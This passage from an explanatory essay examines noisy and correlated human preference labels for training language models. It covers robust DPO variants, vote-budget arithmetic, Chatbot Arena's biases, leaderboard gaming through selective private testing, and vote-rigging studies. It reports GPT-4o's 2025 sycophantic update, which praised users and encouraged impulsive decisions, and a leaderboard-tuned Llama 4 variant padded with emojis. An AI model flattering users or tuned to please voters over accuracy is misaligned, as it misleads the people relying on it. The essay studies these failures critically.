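Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO, which estimates reliability during training, finds the true value if the model's own predictions are perfectly calibrated. In a test with injected noise and a small model, the estimates stayed close to the true values. They also compared the method with the two simpler corrections, on preference data without added flips. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

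| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| rDPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Across four training methods and both models, RE-PO improved on the standard version in all eight cases and on label smoothing in six. But it still needs a good initial estimate of reliability. The Mistral result of 35.5% came from starting at 90%, while starting at 75% or 99% gave only about 31% and lost most of the gain.

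Wang and colleagues propose a loss that needs only an upper limit on the noise rate. If $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, their UDPO loss is

$$L_{UDPO} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying the fraction by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the probability of seeing the recorded label if the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula and the label is then randomly flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same reliability for every annotator. RE-PO also uses it when training with DPO.

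UDPO differs from rDPO most on labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned. The table shows how hard a label pulls on the score gap when the assumed noise rate is 20%:

| Loss | Label agrees with a gap of 1 | Label contradicts a gap of 1 | Label contradicts a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
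| UDPO | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

Under UDPO, a label has almost no effect on training if the model gives it a very low probability of being correct. This reduces the harm from misclicks, but it also weakens valid corrections. If the model has learned to strongly prefer answers with links, labels from the few annotators who check the links will barely change that preference.

Wang and colleagues prove that assuming too much noise does no harm, as long as the assumed rate is below 50%. But the proof assumes that one answer is always truly preferred. Suppose 60% of gardeners want the quick fix and 40% want the full list, and nobody makes a mistake. A developer who assumes 40% noise to be safe will train the model as if everyone wanted the quick fix. The method therefore suits questions with a right answer much better than questions of taste.

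Wang and colleagues averaged win rates over the two datasets and three levels of added noise. Llama-3.2-3B scored 71.4% with DPO, 70.7% with label smoothing, 84.7% with rDPO and 85.9% with UDPO. Qwen-3-1.7B scored 65.9%, 63.6%, 74.5% and 79.4% with the same methods, in the same order. Without added flips, UDPO also beat DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models, by 74.3% to 65.4% on one and 60.6% to 56.3% on the other.

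rDPO did worse than DPO in Cao and colleagues' tests but much better in Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues added random flips, the kind of noise rDPO is designed for, but this can't fully explain the difference, because rDPO also beat DPO on their data without added flips. The datasets and judges also differed, and Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method. Label smoothing has the weakest support, since it lowered the average below ordinary DPO for both of Wang and colleagues' models and gained only about a point in Cao and colleagues' DPO comparison.

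### More votes or more pairs

A project with a fixed number of votes can collect several on each pair or one on each of many pairs. The two options can be roughly compared using the sample-size formula. If training with noisy labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as training with clean ones, each noisy label is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one.

If annotators are wrong 30% of the time, a single vote is worth $0.4^2$, or 0.16, so three votes on three different pairs are worth 0.48. A majority of three votes on one pair is wrong 21.6% of the time and is worth $0.568^2$, or 0.32. Spreading the votes over three pairs is therefore worth 50% more, provided that new pairs take no extra resources to produce.

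If creating a pair takes as much work as $c$ votes, one vote per pair gives a value of $0.16/(1+c)$ per unit of work, and three votes give $0.32/(3+c)$. These are equal when $c$ is about 1. Once a pair costs more than a vote to create, the project should vote on it more than once. The break-even cost depends on the error rate:

| Each vote is wrong | Value of three pairs with one vote each | Value of one pair with three votes | Three votes pay off if a pair costs more than |
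|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1.92 | 0.89 | 4.1 votes |
| 20% of the time | 1.08 | 0.63 | 1.7 votes |
| 30% of the time | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.0 vote |
| 40% of the time | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.7 votes |

When a language model writes the answers, a new pair takes almost no work to produce, so one vote on each is the better choice. OpenAssistant's pairs took much more work because volunteers wrote the replies. An evenly grown tree with three pairs took 36 tasks besides the rankings, or 12 per pair, which is far above the break-even point. Much of that work also produced examples for supervised fine-tuning, but three votes are still slightly better even if only a tenth of the work is counted toward the pairs, so by this estimate OpenAssistant was right to ask for three rankings.

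This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that mistakes are random and independent, that all pairs are equally hard and equally useful, and that the theoretical formula describes real training. It leaves out the benefit of variety, although a new prompt may teach the model something that another vote can't. It also assumes that the project reduces the three votes to one label. A majority vote treats a 2–1 result like a 3–0 result, so a project that trains on all the votes would lose less by collecting several for the same pair.

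### Tests with a fixed budget

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared the two strategies directly, though not on preference pairs. They had a budget of 12,000 labels for each of four language tasks and drew the labels from datasets in which several people had labelled every item. One version used 12,000 items with one label each. Another used 4,000 items with a majority of three. A third labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items where the label contradicted the model most. The scores, averaged over up to three models, were:

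| Task | 12,000 items, one label | 4,000 items, three labels | 10,000 items, 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Training on one label per item gave better results than training on majority votes for every task and model. The differences are small, and on the news questions well within the variation between runs, but their consistency is convincing. New items cost nothing because the texts already existed, and the result agrees with the illustration for that case.

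Targeted relabelling did slightly better still. Choosing the 1,000 items at random worked worse on all four tasks, so the gain came from how the items were selected. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels the method selected were wrong. A preference project could do the same by requesting more votes where a label contradicts the reward model, instead of deleting or flipping the label. A second expert might then support the horticulturist who rejected a harmful dose of fertiliser.

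Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion about evaluation. Rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments, with three professional translators rating each segment, and simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets. They measured stability by how often a second study confirmed all the significant differences between systems that the first had found.

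The documents in that study also already existed, and the raters were experts. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may apply less well to non-experts, and they cite earlier research in which each translation needed at least 15 ratings from crowd workers to get an accurate score. One rating per item can be enough to rank whole systems, because errors average out over many items, but getting the right verdict on a particular item takes more raters. Training is closer to ranking systems, while checking a disputed label or writing a test question is closer to judging a particular item.

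Sun and colleagues varied the amount and quality of annotation separately. In more than 12,000 training runs, they combined six noise levels with four amounts of data, six language models and other variations. A preference project could run a small version of this experiment to decide how to balance collecting more votes on each pair against collecting more pairs, since the right balance depends on its model and annotators.

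They also question the rule that both answers in a pair must respond to the same prompt, and argue from theory that comparisons across prompts can be more informative. An annotator might judge whether a reply to a question about chess is more helpful than a reply to a question about tomatoes. Such comparisons would have suited OpenAssistant, because they turn existing replies into new pairs without more writing. But they may be harder to judge, and if that raises the error rate from 30 to 40%, each vote loses three-quarters of its value.

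Even a project that mostly collects one vote per pair needs several people to label some of the same pairs. Otherwise it can't calculate an agreement rate or compare annotators on the same items. It could collect one vote on every pair, send a small random sample to several people, and use the remaining votes to recheck pairs where the reward model's prediction differs from the label.

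## Whether a crowd's errors cancel: public voting since OpenAssistant

Estimates of how much noise a model can tolerate during training usually assume that annotators make mistakes independently. This assumption matters more as the crowd grows, because averaging many votes almost eliminates individual mistakes but leaves the judgments and errors that voters share. OpenAssistant aimed to collect three rankings for each set of replies, whereas the largest public voting site has collected more than ten million votes on language models.

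### When a hundred votes count as nine

Statisticians measure shared error with a correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if one annotator's mistake says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. If every two annotators have the same correlation, $n$ votes reduce the random error in the average only as much as this many independent votes would:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

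The formula comes from adding up the errors. The variance of a sum of $n$ errors has $n$ terms for the individual errors and $n(n-1)$ terms for the covariances between pairs of errors. If the annotators' errors are independent, the covariances are zero. With 100 annotators there are 9,900 covariance terms, so even a weak correlation can outweigh the individual errors. At $\rho = 0.1$ the variance is 10.9 times what it would be with independent errors, and 100 votes are about as reliable as nine independent ones.

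| Votes | Worth at $\rho = 0.01$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.1$ | Worth at $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

The value never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.1 no crowd is worth more than ten independent people.

Annotators' errors can be correlated even if the annotators don't collude. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time on nine out of ten pairs. In the remaining pair, the worse answer contains a convincing invented link, and each annotator is right only 25% of the time. Their average accuracy is 70%, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.11.

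| Votes per pair | Accuracy of the majority, independent errors | Accuracy of the majority, with the invented links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% |

With three votes, the shared weakness lowers the majority's accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 101, the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the pairs with links, and adding more votes would only make both results more certain. The level of agreement doesn't reveal these errors, because about three-quarters of the annotators agree in each case.

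### Free models in exchange for votes

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. People had submitted more than 10 million such evaluations by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that the site is free for individuals and that Arena says it attracts tens of millions of visitors a month.

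OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly worked for an open dataset that might help them later. Arena's visitors get an answer to their own question straight away, which is a better reason to come back. But they get it before they vote, so they benefit even if they vote carelessly. Arena also doesn't need people to write replies, a task OpenAssistant never had enough volunteers for.

Arena pays for all this by selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' feedback. It became a company in April 2025 and launched the service that September. Constantin reports that annualised revenue reached $100 million within eight months, though customers pay by use and the income is not guaranteed to recur. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). OpenAssistant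 had donated computing power but nothing to sell, and it closed when its team could no longer justify the upkeep.

A rival called Yupp also let the public try models for free and sold evaluations to AI companies. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying customers, but closed on 31 March 2026 because it had not found enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

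*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI companies collect most of the feedback people give to chatbots and keep it private, while open projects must give people another reason to contribute. Drawing on experience from open-source software and citizen science, the paper recommends building specialised models for particular communities. Members would then give feedback to improve a model they use, and the data would also go into a shared public pool. OpenAssistant had part of this arrangement once its chat site opened, but its contributors had already done most of the work by then.

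Points are another possible motive. OpenAssistant's points depended largely on whether other volunteers liked a contribution. *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes dividing contributors into groups, training a version of the model on each group's feedback, and awarding points according to how close each version comes to an expert's target. This would stop contributors from earning points by pleasing each other. So far the researchers have tested the points only in simulations built on film ratings, with one randomly chosen user's taste as the expert target. A real project would still have to decide whose judgement to use as the target.

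### What contributors agree to

People who wrote for OpenAssistant knew that they were writing for a public dataset, but users of an ordinary chatbot may not know what happens to their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate possible answers. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably don't realise that people may read their chats, and some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they write secret.

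This arrangement combines real questions with trained raters, but the consent is weaker. It also reintroduces the problem that OpenAssistant had with rankings by strangers, because the contractors first have to write down what they believe the user wanted, and they may guess wrong.

ShareLM, a browser plugin, lets people review their chatbot conversations and choose which to donate to research. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that also asks contributors what they were trying to do, whether it worked and how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 5. Contributors can view or delete their submissions at any time, and communities can run their own copy and change the questions.

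In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports about ChatGPT. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet they failed to achieve their goal in 23.1% of the conversations. The satisfaction score alone would have overstated how well the model did. The failure rate is less informative about ordinary use because the students chose which conversations to report. They also took part for a chance to win one of six $50 gift cards. Ojewale and colleagues warn that when donating takes effort, it attracts people with particular motives, so better consent can come with a less typical crowd.

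### A taste for length and formatting

On Arena, the best-known shared bias is a preference for long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Arena's researchers examined it in *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) and added the two answers' style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \lambda \cdot z_{AB}\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings of the two models, and $z_{AB}$ lists the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The weights $\lambda$ show how much each difference sways voters. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the ratings and weights together, so the ratings describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

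Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, a gap of 0.58 on the formula's scale. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that gap, the corrected gap is 0.28, and A should win 57% of votes against equally long answers.

The correction treats padding and useful detail the same way. If A's answers are longer because they mention a risk that B overlooks, the correction attributes some of the credit for the warning to length. It also doesn't remove biases that nobody has measured. An answer can contain flattery, false confidence or invented links without being longer or having more headings.

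Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the result, is much more critical. Its staff examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52%. They describe a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for the leaderboard, that answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis instead of a simple reply. But if the comparison left out ties, coin flips would have disagreed with Surge about half the time, so 52% suggests an unusual sample or very poor judgement by the crowd. GPT-4 had earlier agreed with 87% of Arena votes, ties excluded, though this is reassuring only if GPT-4 does not share the voters' bias toward long, well-formatted answers.

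### Checking the facts separately

Arena has since acknowledged that votes may miss factual errors, because checking every claim by hand is slow. In 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with an automated fact-check. Software extracts the claims in both answers that can be checked online, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. By default, this comparison gets 25% of the weight and the human votes get 75%.

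The audit covered more than two million claims in about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five. If errors were spread evenly, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Voters' ratings of the models were only weakly related to factual accuracy, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points when accuracy counted for more.

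A weak relationship between models' scores does not prove that voters prefer false answers. Voters may care more about whether an answer solves their problem, and a model that makes no checkable claims cannot lose the factual comparison. The auditors are also language models, so they could miss errors that models have in common, although Arena calibrated them against verified examples. Still, the result means that public votes would be a poor measure of factual accuracy for anyone training on them, even if they recorded people's preferences accurately.

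### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their feedback probably made the flattery worse.

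The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and got good results from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

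A larger trial would probably not have helped. If a million users' errors about whether the new version was better had a correlation of 0.1, their votes would carry as much information as ten independent ones. If they all enjoyed flattery to the same degree, the average vote would also be biased by that amount, however many people voted. Testing the model on the same kind of feedback that had shaped it could only confirm the bias, whereas the few experts were looking for different things.

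People also often vote before they can tell whether an answer helped. Suppose a gardener with yellowing tomatoes has already decided to buy fertiliser. An answer that supports the plan gets a thumbs-up within seconds, and the plants die two weeks later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

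OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the data contributed to the flattery. OpenAI does note that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use those votes to find answers for people to examine, which is less risky than rewarding whatever gets a thumbs-up. By 2026 OpenAI's contractors were training ChatGPT to be less flattering, according to Cox, so the company now uses supervised raters to correct a bias that its users share.

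### Choosing the best of 27

Developers can also deliberately exploit voters' tastes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, according to Cohere, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the study. It found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

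Choosing the highest-rated of several versions can raise a score in two ways. One is luck. If 27 equally good versions each get a slightly inaccurate rating, the highest rating will probably be too high. The versions may also really differ, so that the developer finds the one that best suits Arena's voters. New votes on the released model will correct the lucky score but not the second effect, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

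LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* deals mainly with how much luck can boost a model's rating. It puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a rating by about six points, so the best of 50 equal models should be rated about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of votes, but it can change the order of models that are nearly tied.

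On the second effect, LMArena argued that helping developers find their best models is good. That is true to the extent that Arena's voters want what other users need. If voters overvalue emojis, private testing helps developers find the version whose emojis voters like most.

The two sides also disagreed about access to data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. It also reports that training on Arena data could improve a model's result on the Arena-Hard test by up to 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain is not firm evidence about human votes. It said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers, and that large companies often have several of them. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard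 by its official statistics, against 8.8% in the study, which it said had left out models such as Llama and Gemma.

LMArena was right that a gain on Arena-Hard is not the same as a gain on Arena. But Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that the data help developers prepare for the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. Willison criticised the platform's early replies on Twitter for not addressing the point that most interested him, that companies could submit dozens of models and hide all but the best one.

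The platform did agree to state openly that any provider may test several versions, to mark models it had retired, and to label some new scores "provisional". That label applies when a provider has tested more than ten versions at once, and stays until the released model has 2,000 new votes. These rules limit lucky scores, but they do not require companies to publish the results of the versions they abandoned, which would show how extensively each company had searched for the version voters liked best.

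### Rigged votes and borrowed judgements

People who coordinate their votes have a correlation of 1, so they count as one voter with many ballots. Their votes can change rankings because leading models are often nearly tied. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on an offline copy of Chatbot Arena without its defences and found that about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred added votes could raise a model's rank.

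Neither result shows that anyone had rigged the real leaderboard. Chatbot Arena already blocked bots, limited how quickly people could vote and looked for suspicious users. Its developers worked with Huang and colleagues and began adding logins and more tests to tell people from bots. These measures make an attack more expensive, but they also discourage honest volunteers.

Annotators can also coordinate less deliberately, by asking the same chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment, about 30% of workers used one, and asking workers not to and making copying harder roughly halved that rate.

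Those workers were writing summaries, which takes longer than choosing between two answers, so the rate for preference votes may be lower. But using the same model could still make annotators' errors much less independent. Suppose 40% of annotators let the same model choose for them, and it makes mistakes as often as people do. There is a 16% chance that two randomly chosen annotators both used it, so the correlation between their errors is 0.16, and 100 votes provide about as much information as six independent ones. The agreement rate would rise, and the project's organizers might take that as a sign of quality.

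OpenAssistant's search for telltale chatbot phrases would not detect this, because a vote contains no text. Projects can ask annotators to give reasons, though a chatbot can write those too. Skywork AI instead openly gave its annotators AI assistants, so it at least knew which tools they used.

### Telling careful users from careless ones

Ordinary users are good judges of whether an answer meets their needs, but developers cannot insert test questions into their private conversations. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest testing users by generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, and counting how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer.

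Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model, and let $\eta$ be a particular user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. The probability that this user prefers the stronger model is

$$P(\text{stronger}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If careful users prefer the stronger model 74% of the time, a fully attentive user will choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 will choose it in about 27. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then works out how attentive each person probably is. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it alternates between these two steps until the estimates settle.

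The votes alone are not enough to estimate both a user's attentiveness and $\mu$. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ and a user with attentiveness 0.2 and $\mu = 1$ both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate it.

They tested the idea with 400 simulated users who each judged 50 pairs. Careful choices came from a reward model, and careless ones were random. They kept the most attentive 80% of users and trained Qwen2.5-7B on their choices with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, for larger and smaller quality gaps between the two models that wrote the answers. The last column shows the results when careless users are removed using perfect knowledge of who they are.

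| How often careful users prefer the stronger model | All users | Filtered users | Filtered with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% (equal models) | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models were equally good, careful and careless users looked the same and the filter didn't help. In three other comparisons, on two datasets and with different mixes of users, filtering raised the win rate by one to six points. The best share of users to remove depended on how many were careless. If the gap in quality between the models is very large, the trained model learns less because the worse answers are obviously bad.

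These gains come from removing random clicks, the kind of noise that training tolerates best. The filter does not detect shared bias. If the stronger model also flatters more, a user who likes flattery will look especially attentive. When everyone has judged the same number of pairs, the method ranks people by how often they chose the stronger model, so someone who prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless and could lose all influence on training.

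Real users might also behave differently from the simulated ones. Cai and Li note that people may read short answers carefully and skim long ones, but their model gives each person one fixed level of attention. A company using the method would have to show some users worse answers than it could have provided.

### Who counts as the public

Whether errors cancel depends on who is voting. In *Who is the public?*, an essay on a workshop about public feedback for AI, the researcher Jessica Dai (2026) considers several groups that could stand for the public.

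Users are the obvious candidates, and their conversations and posts show how people really use AI. Dai, for example, has studied ChatGPT users through their Reddit posts. But such data rarely show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards, and they leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. Dai describes poll results in which experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative. A site that offers free access to models in return for votes will attract mainly people who want to use them.

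Researchers can instead recruit participants and ask everyone the same questions. This gives them more control but makes the situation less natural. Pay also affects who takes part. Dai says academic studies typically offer up to $10 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that workshop attendees were unsure how this changes the sample.

A third possibility is to let anyone report a problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose evaluating AI systems already in use by combining reports from individuals. People can raise problems that no researcher thought to ask about, but because they choose whether to report, the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to connect public opinion with testing more directly. Its *Democracy and AI* describes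 one programme that asks people around the world what they want from AI and another that turns such wishes into tests for models.

The correlation formula suggests why combining groups is useful. A hundred votes from one community with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent votes. Twenty votes from each of five such communities would be equivalent to about 34, if errors were unrelated across communities. That might be roughly true of local tastes, such as how formal an answer should be, but it is unlikely to be true of invented links, which can fool people in all five communities until somebody clicks on them.
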